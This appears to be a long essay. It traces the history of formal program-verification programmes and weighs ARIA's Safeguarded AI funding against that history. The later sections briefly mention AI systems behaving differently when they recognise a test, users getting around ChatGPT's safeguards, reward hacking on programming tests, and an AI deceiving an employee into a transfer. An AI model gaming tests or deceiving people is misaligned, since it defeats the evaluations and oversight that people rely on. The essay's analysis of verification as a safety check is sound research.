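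Kemmerer was an insider. Yost's *An Interview with Richard A. Kemmerer* (2014) covers his long-term consulting for System Development Corporation, the company behind FDM. Mayer and Lu (1989) thank both Kemmerer and the systems' developers in their guidelines for verification systems, written for the National Computer Security Center, which rated systems for the Defense Department. But his connections matter little here, because he could not have known which systems would last. MacKenzie and Pottinger's history *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997) names FDM, Gypsy and HDM as three sets of tools that the government endorsed for its most secure systems, and all three are on Kemmerer's list in some version.

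### Nine programmes

The table adds four other efforts from the same period and one from this century.

| Programme | Goal | Main funder | Rough scale | Goal met? | Descendant still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm (University of Southern California) | Prove programs that use abstract types | US defence research agency (ARPA) | One research group | No | None |
| FDM (System Development Corporation) | Prove secure systems | US defence and security agencies | About six systems | For designs, not code | None |
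| Gypsy (University of Texas) | Write, specify and prove programs in one language | US security agencies | A finished program of over 4,000 lines | For a few programs | None |
| HDM and Enhanced HDM (SRI) | Prove whole systems, layer by layer | US security agencies | Seven years on one operating system | For some designs | PVS, a proof assistant |
| Stanford Pascal Verifier | Prove Pascal programs | ARPA | One research group | For small programs | Its method of combining procedures, in SMT solvers |
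| LCF (Stanford and Edinburgh) | Machine-checked proofs about programs | ARPA, then Britain's Science Research Council | A handful of people | In part | ML, HOL and Isabelle |
| Boyer–Moore (Edinburgh, SRI and Texas) | Prove theorems about programs automatically | British and US research agencies | Two main authors | In part | ACL2, a theorem prover |
| VIPER (Royal Signals and Radar Establishment) | Prove a processor down to its circuits | British Ministry of Defence | One chip | No | None |
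| Verified Software Initiative | A verifying compiler in everyday use | No central funder | 1,000 person-years hoped for | No | None of its own |

In the 1980s, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a processor for uses where a fault could kill people. Avra Cohn at Cambridge worked on its proof using the HOL theorem prover. She connected the specification to more detailed descriptions of the chip, but her proofs did not cover the individual gates, and she warned that no proof could cover the physical device. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the design, sued the Ministry in 1991 for presenting the chip as proved. The company went into liquidation before a court could rule on the meaning of "proved".

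The Verified Software Initiative grew out of Hoare's grand challenge. It organised conferences and shared test problems, such as a smart card for electronic cash that several teams verified with different tools. Hoare wanted a verifying compiler tried on millions of lines of code. Woodcock and colleagues (2009), in *Verification & Formal Methods*, describe an earlier survey of industrial projects in which no system had exceeded about 300,000 lines. In 2005 Hoare allowed fifteen years, which have passed without such a compiler becoming standard. Verification tools did improve, but most had their own sponsors, so the initiative deserves at most a share of the credit.

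Four of the nine programmes have a descendant in use. But PVS, ACL2, HOL and Isabelle are tools for writing proofs, so they continue the original work and are not byproducts of it. Only two programmes clearly produced something for programmers who have no interest in proof. LCF produced ML's type inference, and the Stanford Pascal Verifier produced the method for combining solvers.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of list. Kemmerer's four systems yielded one descendant, PVS, and no byproduct for ordinary programmers. The other four from the period yielded three descendants and both byproducts. People still talk about LCF, Boyer–Moore and the Stanford Pascal Verifier largely because of what they left, so adding them brings back some of the survivorship bias that Kemmerer's 1986 list avoids. Leaving them out would also distort the count, because Kemmerer was assessing tools for government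 work, not the whole field. Four programmes are also too few to show how often programmes left byproducts, since even if one in four did, a random set of four would contain none about a third of the time.

Counting only tools leaves out the experience people took to other projects. David Musser, one of Affirm's developers, later worked with Alexander Stepanov on generic programming, which led to the C++ Standard Template Library. The library is not a descendant of Affirm, but Musser's years of specifying abstract types may have helped.

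The nine programmes produced two byproducts. This count cannot show what the same money would have produced elsewhere, and there seems to be no comparable inventory of compiler projects from 1986. The programmes also differed in size. LCF was one of the smallest and produced the most, so counting byproducts per dollar might give a quite different picture from counting them per programme.

### The fates of Boyer–Moore and FDM

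Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began in Edinburgh in the early 1970s with a program that proved simple theorems about lists. Its speciality was induction, the method of proving something for all lists by going from each list to the next longer one. Suppose that join(x, y) puts list y after list x, and that "h then t" is a list whose first element is h and whose remainder is t:

```
join(empty, y)    = y
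join(h then t, y) = h then join(t, y)
```

The theorem is that the grouping makes no difference when joining three lists:

```
join(join(x, y), z) = join(x, join(y, z))
```

If x is empty, both sides are join(y, z). If x is an element h followed by a list t, the definition turns the left side into h followed by join(join(t, y), z), and the right side into h followed by join(t, join(y, z)). These are equal if the theorem holds for t, which is one element shorter than x. The theorem holds for the empty list, so it also holds for lists of one element, therefore for lists of two, and so on.

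The prover finds this proof without help. It tries induction on x because join works through its first argument and x is in that position on both sides. For harder theorems, the user first gives it smaller ones to prove, and it applies those automatically in later proofs. At SRI, Boyer–Moore became the main tool for automating proofs about secure systems. Boyer and Moore moved to Texas in the early 1980s and began a new version, ACL2, in 1989. Matt Kaufmann later became its other main author.

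In 1995, the year after Intel's division bug became public, Intel's rival AMD wanted to be sure its K5 processor divided correctly. Moore, Kaufmann and Tom Lynch of AMD used ACL2 to prove that the chip's division program always gives the exact quotient, correctly rounded. Testing cannot establish this, because there are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to try. David Russinoff then applied ACL2 to the arithmetic circuits of AMD's Athlon processor and found errors that extensive testing had missed, in time to fix them before manufacture.

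AMD turned to proof because of a competitor's expensive mistake, but the prover it used had by then been in development for more than twenty years. Intel used HOL Light, from the LCF line, for similar problems. Both companies relied on tools from people who had set out to prove things about programs, and the model checkers of the time could not easily replace these tools for arithmetic. This is good evidence of additionality, but only for a few very demanding customers.

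FDM, the Formal Development Methodology, also had demanding customers, and System Development Corporation struggled with it on Autodin II, a planned military data network. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an account in which programmers treated the formal specifications like code and could not understand them. The company then gave the specifications to mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The specification and the program were "in a race to finish, and code won", and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the program it was supposed to define.

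The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network. It taught the programmers the formal notation and made the mathematicians check the code. Even so, they wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right amount of detail. Blacker received the government's highest security rating, A1, in 1991, seven years after development began.

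In *My View of the Prehistory & History*, Berry (2019) recalls consulting for the FDM group. In another set of slides, *The Prehistory and History of RE (+ SE) as Seen by Me*, he credits the group's tools with some half dozen secure systems for the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. He adds that he "would have been crazy to" use formal methods to write the tools, and that neither he nor his colleagues did.

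Government support may have helped end the line. Once the government endorsed a verification tool, its developers had to convert it to run on Multics, a large time-sharing system, just as customers were moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use it. Stephen Walker, who directed the Defense Department's computer security work, said officials had "basically submerged" the technology without advancing it. HDM faced the same rules and still has a descendant, so the rules cannot fully explain why the line ended. FDM was also built for one kind of customer, whereas anyone with a suitable theorem to prove could use Boyer–Moore.

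### What the US military paid for

Military interest in proof began with time-sharing in the 1960s, when several people's programs first shared one computer's memory. Teams the government asked to break into such systems always succeeded, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, concluded that nobody could make a system secure by informal means. He wanted every request for data to pass through a small "security kernel", and he wanted a proof that this kernel followed a mathematical model of security. Schell and his colleagues wanted proof, not just fewer errors, because an attacker looks for the one case that nobody tested.

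The most influential model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, had two main rules. A user with secret clearance may not read top-secret files, and a program that reads secret files may not write to unclassified ones. The second rule stops a hostile program from copying secrets to where others can read them. But a program can also leak secrets without writing anything. If reading a shared file prevents others from changing it, a program with access to secrets can signal 1 by reading the file and 0 by leaving it alone. A proof that a kernel obeys both rules does not rule out such signals, and designers found that they could slow the signals but not eliminate them.

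In 1972 a panel that Schell had commissioned proposed $8 million of research. It estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely put data of different classifications on one machine. The Air Force's funding stopped suddenly in 1976. Walker, at the Defense Department, restarted the effort in 1978 and wrote in 1980 that he had made verification the "single primary technology development activity" of his initiative.

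MacKenzie and Pottinger follow what became of several systems from these years that people tried to verify, whereas Kemmerer lists verification tools.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| PSOS, SRI's "provably secure" operating system | A 400-page specification after seven years, with little of the code proved |
| UCLA's secure version of Unix | 35 to 40 percent of the kernel verified, never finished |
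| Autodin II | Certified two and a half years late, cancelled in 1982 |
| Encrypted Packet Interface | Proof of over 4,000 lines completed with Gypsy |
| SCOMP, by Honeywell | First A1 rating, in 1985; fewer than 30 sold |
| Security kernel for DEC's VAX computers | Passed field tests, never sold |
| Blacker | A1 rating in 1991 |

None of the seven left a tool that programmers still use, though PSOS's design influenced CHERI, a much later project on protecting memory in hardware. Four of the seven reached a certificate or a finished proof, but little followed from them. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* calls SCOMP the first commercially available formally verified operating system. Honeywell never recovered its costs on SCOMP, and it dropped the formal work when it considered a new version, because its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent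 over the next rating down.

SCOMP's A1 rating also meant less than its description suggests. It required a proof that the design followed the security model, but no proof that the code followed the design. Boyer and Moore called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. Peter Neumann, who worked on PSOS, defended design proofs as the most useful place to spend effort. He argued that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the manufacturer would be selling a version three or four releases later. His argument explains why sponsors accepted less than full correctness, but it does not make A1 a success by that standard.

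These records allow a partial test of Wayne's claim that investment in formal methods was marginal until 1996 and did not fall afterwards. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote one estimate that fewer than 200 people could verify code in this way. If each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure for the 1980s, the total would have been less than $20 million a year. That is little for a field that hoped to change how people write all software, so Wayne seems to be right about the size of the investment.

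The claim of steadiness fits less well. The money came from few sponsors, and a participant said the Defense Department had difficulty recovering from the pause caused by the 1976 cut. However, Wayne was disputing that there was a collapse after 1996, and MacKenzie and Pottinger found that even proofs of designs were no more common in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a renaissance after "decades in the shadows", which is consistent with Wayne's view that there was little earlier popularity to lose. The military's share still mattered more than its size suggests, because it helped pay for most of the systems on Kemmerer's list. Without the hope of proof, these sponsors would have had much less reason to support theorem provers.

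### seL4, CompCert and HACMS

Some later programmes reached much of their original goal, so their value does not depend on byproducts. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA built the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, and proved that its approximately 10,000 lines of C do everything their specification requires. The developers of UCLA's kernel had claimed in the 1970s that they could verify all of it with enough resources. seL4 suggests that their claim was plausible, though verifying a whole kernel took three more decades and better tools. At INRIA, Xavier Leroy built CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires.

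Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compare what the two cost:

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 42,000 lines of code and proof |
| Effort | 2 person-years for the code, 11 for the proof, 9 for tools | 3 person-years |
| Speed | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival | Output 12 percent slower than that of the GCC compiler at its second optimisation level |

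Huang and colleagues give higher totals, 31.2 person-years for seL4 and 6 for CompCert, perhaps because they count later work. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, seL4 cost between $440 and $620 per line of code. Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert needed less effort partly because a correct compiler is easier to specify than a correct kernel, and partly because a compiler's passes can be proved separately.

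Assuming 220 working days a year, the seL4 team produced two to four verified lines per person per day, depending on whether the work on tools is counted. Specialists using Gypsy in the 1980s produced two to six. Lines are a crude measure, and proving a kernel fully correct is harder than most of what Gypsy's users attempted. Better tools seem to have helped people prove more about each line rather than verify more lines per day.

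Both successes relied on earlier programmes. The seL4 team used Isabelle, which descends from LCF. They also proved that seL4 can keep two groups of programs from influencing each other. This property is close to noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined at SRI in the 1980s as an alternative to Bell and LaPadula's rules. The military security work therefore contributed an idea that is still used, even where none of its tools are.

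DARPA, as ARPA is now called, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. The programme tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles against remote attack. It began with a "red team" of professional attackers, who had six weeks and all the source code. They told a small quadcopter to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and took control of the quadcopter in flight.

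Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the whole system was free of memory errors, ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and eventually delivered every valid message it received to the motors. The red team had another six weeks with the code and could not break in.

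In the next, harder test, the quadcopter had two processors, one to control the flight and one to handle the mission, including messages from the ground. The mission processor now ran an ordinary Linux system with a camera program beside the verified communication code, and seL4 kept the two apart. The researchers gave the red team full control of the Linux side. The attackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they never got out of their partition, and the quadcopter flew on. The same approach protected Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

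These are the best direct results in the field's history, but they come from people who ran the programme, and the test had no comparison group. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so checking the sender of each message would have stopped some of the first attacks. A team that rewrote the software with equal care but without proofs might also have survived six weeks. The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access. The proof about messages covers only those that reach the quadcopter, so it does not protect against radio jamming. Most of the 80,000 lines also had no proof of full correctness. The second test is stronger evidence about proof because the attackers were already inside and needed to find a flaw in the barrier, but it did not subject an unverified kernel to the same attack.

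Fisher and colleagues compare eight verified systems, including a web browser and a file system, and call all of them research prototypes except seL4 and CompCert. Selection affects this evidence too, since anyone who considers only those two will overestimate how often such projects succeed.

Fisher and colleagues write that the two finished proofs were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, because they gave the agency some confidence that the programme could work. The sponsors of PSOS and Autodin II had no comparable examples to judge by. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists several newer DARPA programmes. One of them, PROVERS, aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. System Development Corporation had already met this problem when its programmers could not read the specifications.

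## What the history implies for funding guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the approach behind HACMS to artificial intelligence. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI's outputs must pass a mathematical check against a safety specification before they take effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design and argues that AI systems that could do as much harm as an aircraft or a nuclear power plant should meet standards at least as strict. Its seventeen co-authors include Jeannette Wing, who had recommended deliberately partial methods in 1996, and Clark Barrett, known for the SMT solver cvc5, a descendant of Stanford's CVC.

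Guaranteed-safe AI is a more ambitious goal than Hoare's was in 1969, because it covers an AI's effects on the world as well as the behaviour of software. It may well fail, but its supporters can argue that the attempt would still produce tools worth the money. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already committed £59m to a programme of this kind.

### How the check would work

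A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Take an invented example in which an AI controls the pump of a storm-water tank. According to the world model, rain raises the water by 2 to 5 centimetres an hour, and the pump lowers it by 4 when it is on. The specification requires the level to stay at or below 90 centimetres for the next six hours. The level is now 80, and the AI proposes to save electricity by leaving the pump off for two hours. The verifier calculates the highest level that the model allows:

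| Hours from now | Pump off for two hours | Pump off for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 86 |
| 3 | 91 | 87 |
| 6 | 94 | 90 |

The verifier rejects the plan because the water could reach 91 centimetres in the third hour. The AI then proposes starting the pump after one hour, and this plan passes. The verifier calculates with intervals, as a sound static analyser does. It checks only the plan, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network that produced it.

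The proof depends on the 5-centimetre figure. In a storm that brings 10, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. A more cautious model could allow for 10 centimetres, but then no plan would pass, because the level could reach 92 within two hours even with the pump running. One remedy is a simple backup, such as an emergency drain, which takes over when the inflow exceeds what the model allows. The verifier then only has to show that the AI never brings the tank to a level from which the backup could not recover, which may require looking only an hour or two ahead.

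Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide a comparable limit. Testers may miss a dangerous input, and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. But the comparison supports engineering theory more than formal proof, because bridge builders rely on calculations with generous safety margins.

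### Disagreement over what proofs can cover

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, answered its critics in early 2025. She argued that the approach merited serious investment before anyone could know the outcome, but did not claim that it would succeed or deal with every risk from AI. She added that "just" securing all critical software would be a major achievement. An AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas a proof removes the bugs that both are looking for. Her point about software comes close to the argument from byproducts, though for Ammann secure software is also part of the purpose.

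Andrew Dickson, who wrote a critique of the approach, doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with partly verified software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

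Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Advocates of guaranteed safety hope to prove that such a machine cannot produce a dangerous virus. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann thinks a guarantee requires much less than predicting those effects. A checker could block the DNA unless it could rule out that any protein the DNA encodes might help a virus enter a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

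Her answer shows that Dickson's standard is too high for this threat, because a safe limit doesn't require an exact forecast. But even this check is beyond current abilities, as she concedes, and DNA can do harm in other ways, for instance if somebody inserts it directly into cells.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down an offer of co-authorship. He complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they discuss feasibility, but about the general AI systems that companies are building now when they discuss importance. He would welcome better software security, but says "it's not really an AI safety agenda".

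Ammann accepts part of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what is safe to say in ordinary language. She recommends it for power grids and supply chains instead, and expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection. They might, but they would leave out some of the systems that worry people most.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out a more direct connection between security and AI safety. A foreign government might steal a company's well-behaved AI and remove its restraints. Verified software could make the theft harder. On this point Hatfield-Dodds separates security from safety too sharply, though preventing theft does not make the original model any better behaved.

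### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, and is due to end in late 2027. It had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. It hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only under such guarantees.

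The machine-learning strand was to produce AI that could work with the tools. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from June, ARIA offered £18m to a single non-profit organisation. The organisation had to find at least £3.6m elsewhere and have strong security and a board committed to serving society at large. Companies could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. ARIA also asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for the progress AI would make anyway.

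In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the strand. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because many of the abilities it wanted would "come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

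ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems such as supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. That removed much of the reason for demonstrating a safer way to release it. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Kathleen Fisher, who previously led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

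Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18m to open-source verification tools, starting with cybersecurity, and is no longer based on the hope of timely international agreement on checking AI outputs. One tool would be a common language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Another would be a database of models and theorems that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof, so that many AI agents could work on it at once. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL.

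ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still lists a total of £59m. In September 2026 the agency opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects, with a first cut-off on 31 October, and warned that it might make no awards in some rounds. It had planned to notify applicants to an earlier call by 31 July, but on the page it says only that it will announce the winners "in the coming months".

### Why cancelling made sense

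Dalrymple stopped because of his judgement about how much the machine-learning strand would add to what companies were going to do anyway. The strand would have run through 2026 and 2027. If companies were going to develop the same abilities by the end of 2027, the years gained in the net-value formula would be zero, and so would the expected gain, however valuable the abilities were. If companies needed until mid-2028, the strand could have gained half a year at most.

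Funders rarely apply this test before they spend the money. Project Hindsight traced weapons to research that the Defense Department had already paid for. ARIA published no forecast of which abilities would arrive when, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it was right.

A benchmark from September 2025 offers some support. For each of its 12,504 specifications, a model must write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, ordinary language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved since then. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, while Lean, a proof assistant begun by Leonardo de Moura, co-author of the SMT solver Z3, requires a more explicit proof. The models' success therefore depends partly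 on earlier verification research. The tasks differ between languages, though, so the percentages do not measure how much the solver helps.

The benchmark supplies the specifications, and writing them is a large part of the work in a real project. It also has no bearing on the cancelled strand's other purpose, which was to house powerful AI in a secure organisation without a profit motive. Commercial progress may produce the technical abilities by default, but companies have no reason to create such an organisation.

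### What commercial demand covers

Companies have begun to invest in AI that writes proofs about programs. Alcides Fonseca, who studies AI and programming languages, lists three recent announcements in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*. Harmonic uses its agent Aristotle to verify software and hardware. Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor is describing one of Nvidia's low-level languages in Lean to prove that programs for graphics processors are correct. Barrett is one of the people behind &Truth, which plans to prove AI-generated software correct.

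This evidence is thin because it comes from companies with something to sell and includes no figures for customers or revenue. But it shows that investors are already paying people to work on AI-assisted proof. Dalrymple adds that AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and verifying a program is one. Public money is therefore unlikely to bring proofs about ordinary software forward by more than a year or two.

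Companies have less reason to pay for work that benefits everyone. The manuals that define how processors behave run to hundreds of pages of prose, and parts are so ambiguous that two manufacturers can read them differently. A precise version would help anyone who wants to prove something about machine code, but whoever wrote it could not easily charge everyone who used it. Water and electricity companies run old programs that are hard to replace, so they need verified components that fit around the existing system. ARIA wants to fund such components, and it requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which a private supplier might prefer to keep secret.

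The market also neglects the theory behind the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* include "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets". Like many of the others, these projects use category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures fit together. A software company is unlikely to pay for this now, so any useful result would probably owe a lot to ARIA. But companies also neglect research that leads nowhere, and funding such research has no value even if nobody else would have paid for it.

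### What the programme would have to achieve

The net-value formula can at least show how useful a tool would have to be to repay the whole £59m. Suppose the programme has a 20 percent chance of producing a widely used tool, which is close to the two in nine older programmes that left a byproduct for ordinary programmers. Suppose also that the same money would otherwise have bought research worth exactly £59m. The required value then depends on how soon somebody else would have built an equivalent:

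| Delay before others build an equivalent | Extra value the tool must have per year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | £590m |
| 2 years | £148m |
| 5 years | £59m |

ARIA looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so a tool that arrives two years early might repay the programme. Repaying it with a tool that arrives only six months early would be much harder.

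ARIA itself puts the stakes far higher, valuing a robust defence against software attacks at £1 trillion or more a year worldwide. If the programme had a 20 percent chance of bringing one thousandth of that benefit forward by a year, the expected gain would be £200m. However, this estimate is based on cybercrime having cost £5 trillion in 2020, which would have been more than 7 percent of the world's economic output. If the true benefit were a tenth of ARIA's estimate, the expected gain would be £20m. An estimate this large could also be used to justify almost any security project, so it is not a reason to prefer proof over, say, rewriting old programs in Rust.

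The next best alternative to proof, finding and repairing bugs, is improving as well. ARIA cites two discoveries to show how urgent the threat has become. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair such flaws, which reduces the extra value of a proof. How much of that value remains depends on whether defenders can repair bugs faster than attackers find new ones, which they probably can't for old equipment that operators seldom update.

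How much valuable work the programme displaces depends on where its money and people would otherwise have gone. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, and the highest-ranked was forecasting what AI will be able to do. On this evidence, moving money from such work to theory would sacrifice valuable research. But *Expert Survey* spread 53 experts over 105 research areas, and some of the highest scores apparently came from only four ratings each. Few category theorists would otherwise have designed tests for AI models, so the programme displaces more money than talent from that work.

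### Paying for the byproducts directly

If secure software is reason enough for the programme, a funder could simply buy secure software. ARIA's £20m cybersecurity call comes close. It offers three to six teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build components that matter for security and prove their main security properties. A separate team spends one week in every eight trying to break them. Projects that would produce only tools are not eligible.

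ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, that is about £4m, so £20m would pay for roughly five proofs of this size at that cost. ARIA expects a typical team of two to four people to work for 10 to 15 months, or five person-years at most. To match seL4, a team would need AI to make it at least five times as productive. It should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether AI has done so, which makes the call a much better experiment than a general promise of useful tools.

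Funders can buy a result directly only if they can specify it in advance. They can ask for a verified firewall, but nobody in 1975 could have asked for Nelson and Oppen's method for combining decision procedures, which came out of work on a program verifier. This is a reason to spend part of the budget on difficult problems whose results are hard to predict. Such work does not require a single large organisation, since LCF needed only a handful of people. ARIA's move from one £18m award towards many smaller ones is consistent with that history, although one success like LCF is weak evidence about the best size for a project.

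The difference between buying results and hoping for byproducts also affects how ARIA can judge its success. The agency says that a programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Ammann expects other people to build the most consequential applications after the programme has ended, which is compatible with that standard because an application built in 2030 may depend on a tool that nobody else would have made. But anyone who traces that application back to ARIA will face the same problem as the historians of Z3 or ML. The application's builders may have used ARIA's toolkit only because it was free, and might have managed almost as well with Lean or Dafny.

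ARIA could prepare for this now by recording what each early user would have chosen instead and having a few teams attempt the same task with existing tools. The comparison would be much harder to make in 2040.

### Whether the tools would come in time

The earlier byproducts took decades to become useful. Z3 came 28 years after Nelson and Oppen's method, and Astrée's results on flight-control software came 26 years after the Cousots' theory. If ARIA's theorists produce something comparable in 2027 and it takes as long, programmers will have it in the mid-2050s. That would still have some value for software engineering, but it could hardly help with AI systems that arrive in the next few years.

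The delay may be shorter this time. Slow computers and weak solvers held back the earlier methods, and AI agents can now do much of the programming needed to turn a theory into a tool. Getting people to use the tool may take longer than building it, especially in power stations and water systems that cannot shut down for an upgrade. Dalrymple cited the expected speed of AI progress as one reason to start with cybersecurity, where people can find out sooner whether something works. That reason supports the cybersecurity projects better than the theory, which was to take until September 2026 just to define its language in full.

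### Tools that also train AI

ARIA intends AI companies to use its toolkit to train models. A language model can often earn a good score on a programming task by passing the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A proof checker makes this harder, because the program has to be correct in every case the specification covers. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a win-win, since models that are better at proofs would also make the tools more valuable.

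The checker can be trustworthy even if the model is not, for the same reason that LCF could let users write faulty tactics. But training might improve a model's reasoning in general, including its ability to find weaknesses in other people's software. If the toolkit brings better models forward by three months, it may bring their dangerous uses forward by as much. A funder who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should subtract this loss from the toolkit's yearly value.

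AI companies already train models on large collections of Lean proofs, so ARIA's examples may make little difference to what the models can do. In that case the harm is small, but so is the benefit that Dalrymple expects from training. If the examples do improve the models enough to bring a large benefit, the harm could also be large.

In June 2025 ARIA wanted the machine-learning organisation to work in a secure environment to keep its models and concrete algorithmic ideas from leaking, but the verification tools are open by default. Proof checkers are less dangerous than powerful models, and outsiders can trust a checker only if they can inspect it. Still, the published thesis contains no estimate of how much open tools might speed up AI in general.

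### A good investment is not a safety guarantee

These figures provide a reasonable case for funding the cybersecurity projects and a weaker one for funding the theory. Both cases accept a high risk of failure, because one success can justify funding several projects that produce nothing. But a good average return across projects doesn't show that a particular AI is safe. The people near the storm-water tank need its model to be right, even if the research also produced a good firewall.

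Even complete success in cybersecurity would leave most attacks possible. ARIA's claim that defenders can gain the advantage covers only attacks that send data to a machine to exploit faulty code. It excludes attacks that rely on people giving away their passwords, misconfigured systems, or suppliers' products that already contain hostile code. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by its claim account for 30 to 40 percent of the total cost.

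The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires much more. The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the safety specification. A firewall's specification covers which messages may pass, so an AI with permission to send email could persuade an employee to transfer money to a criminal without breaking the firewall's rules. Proving that this can't happen would require specifying deception and modeling how the employee might react. Ammann herself does not recommend the approach for problems that depend on what one person will do.
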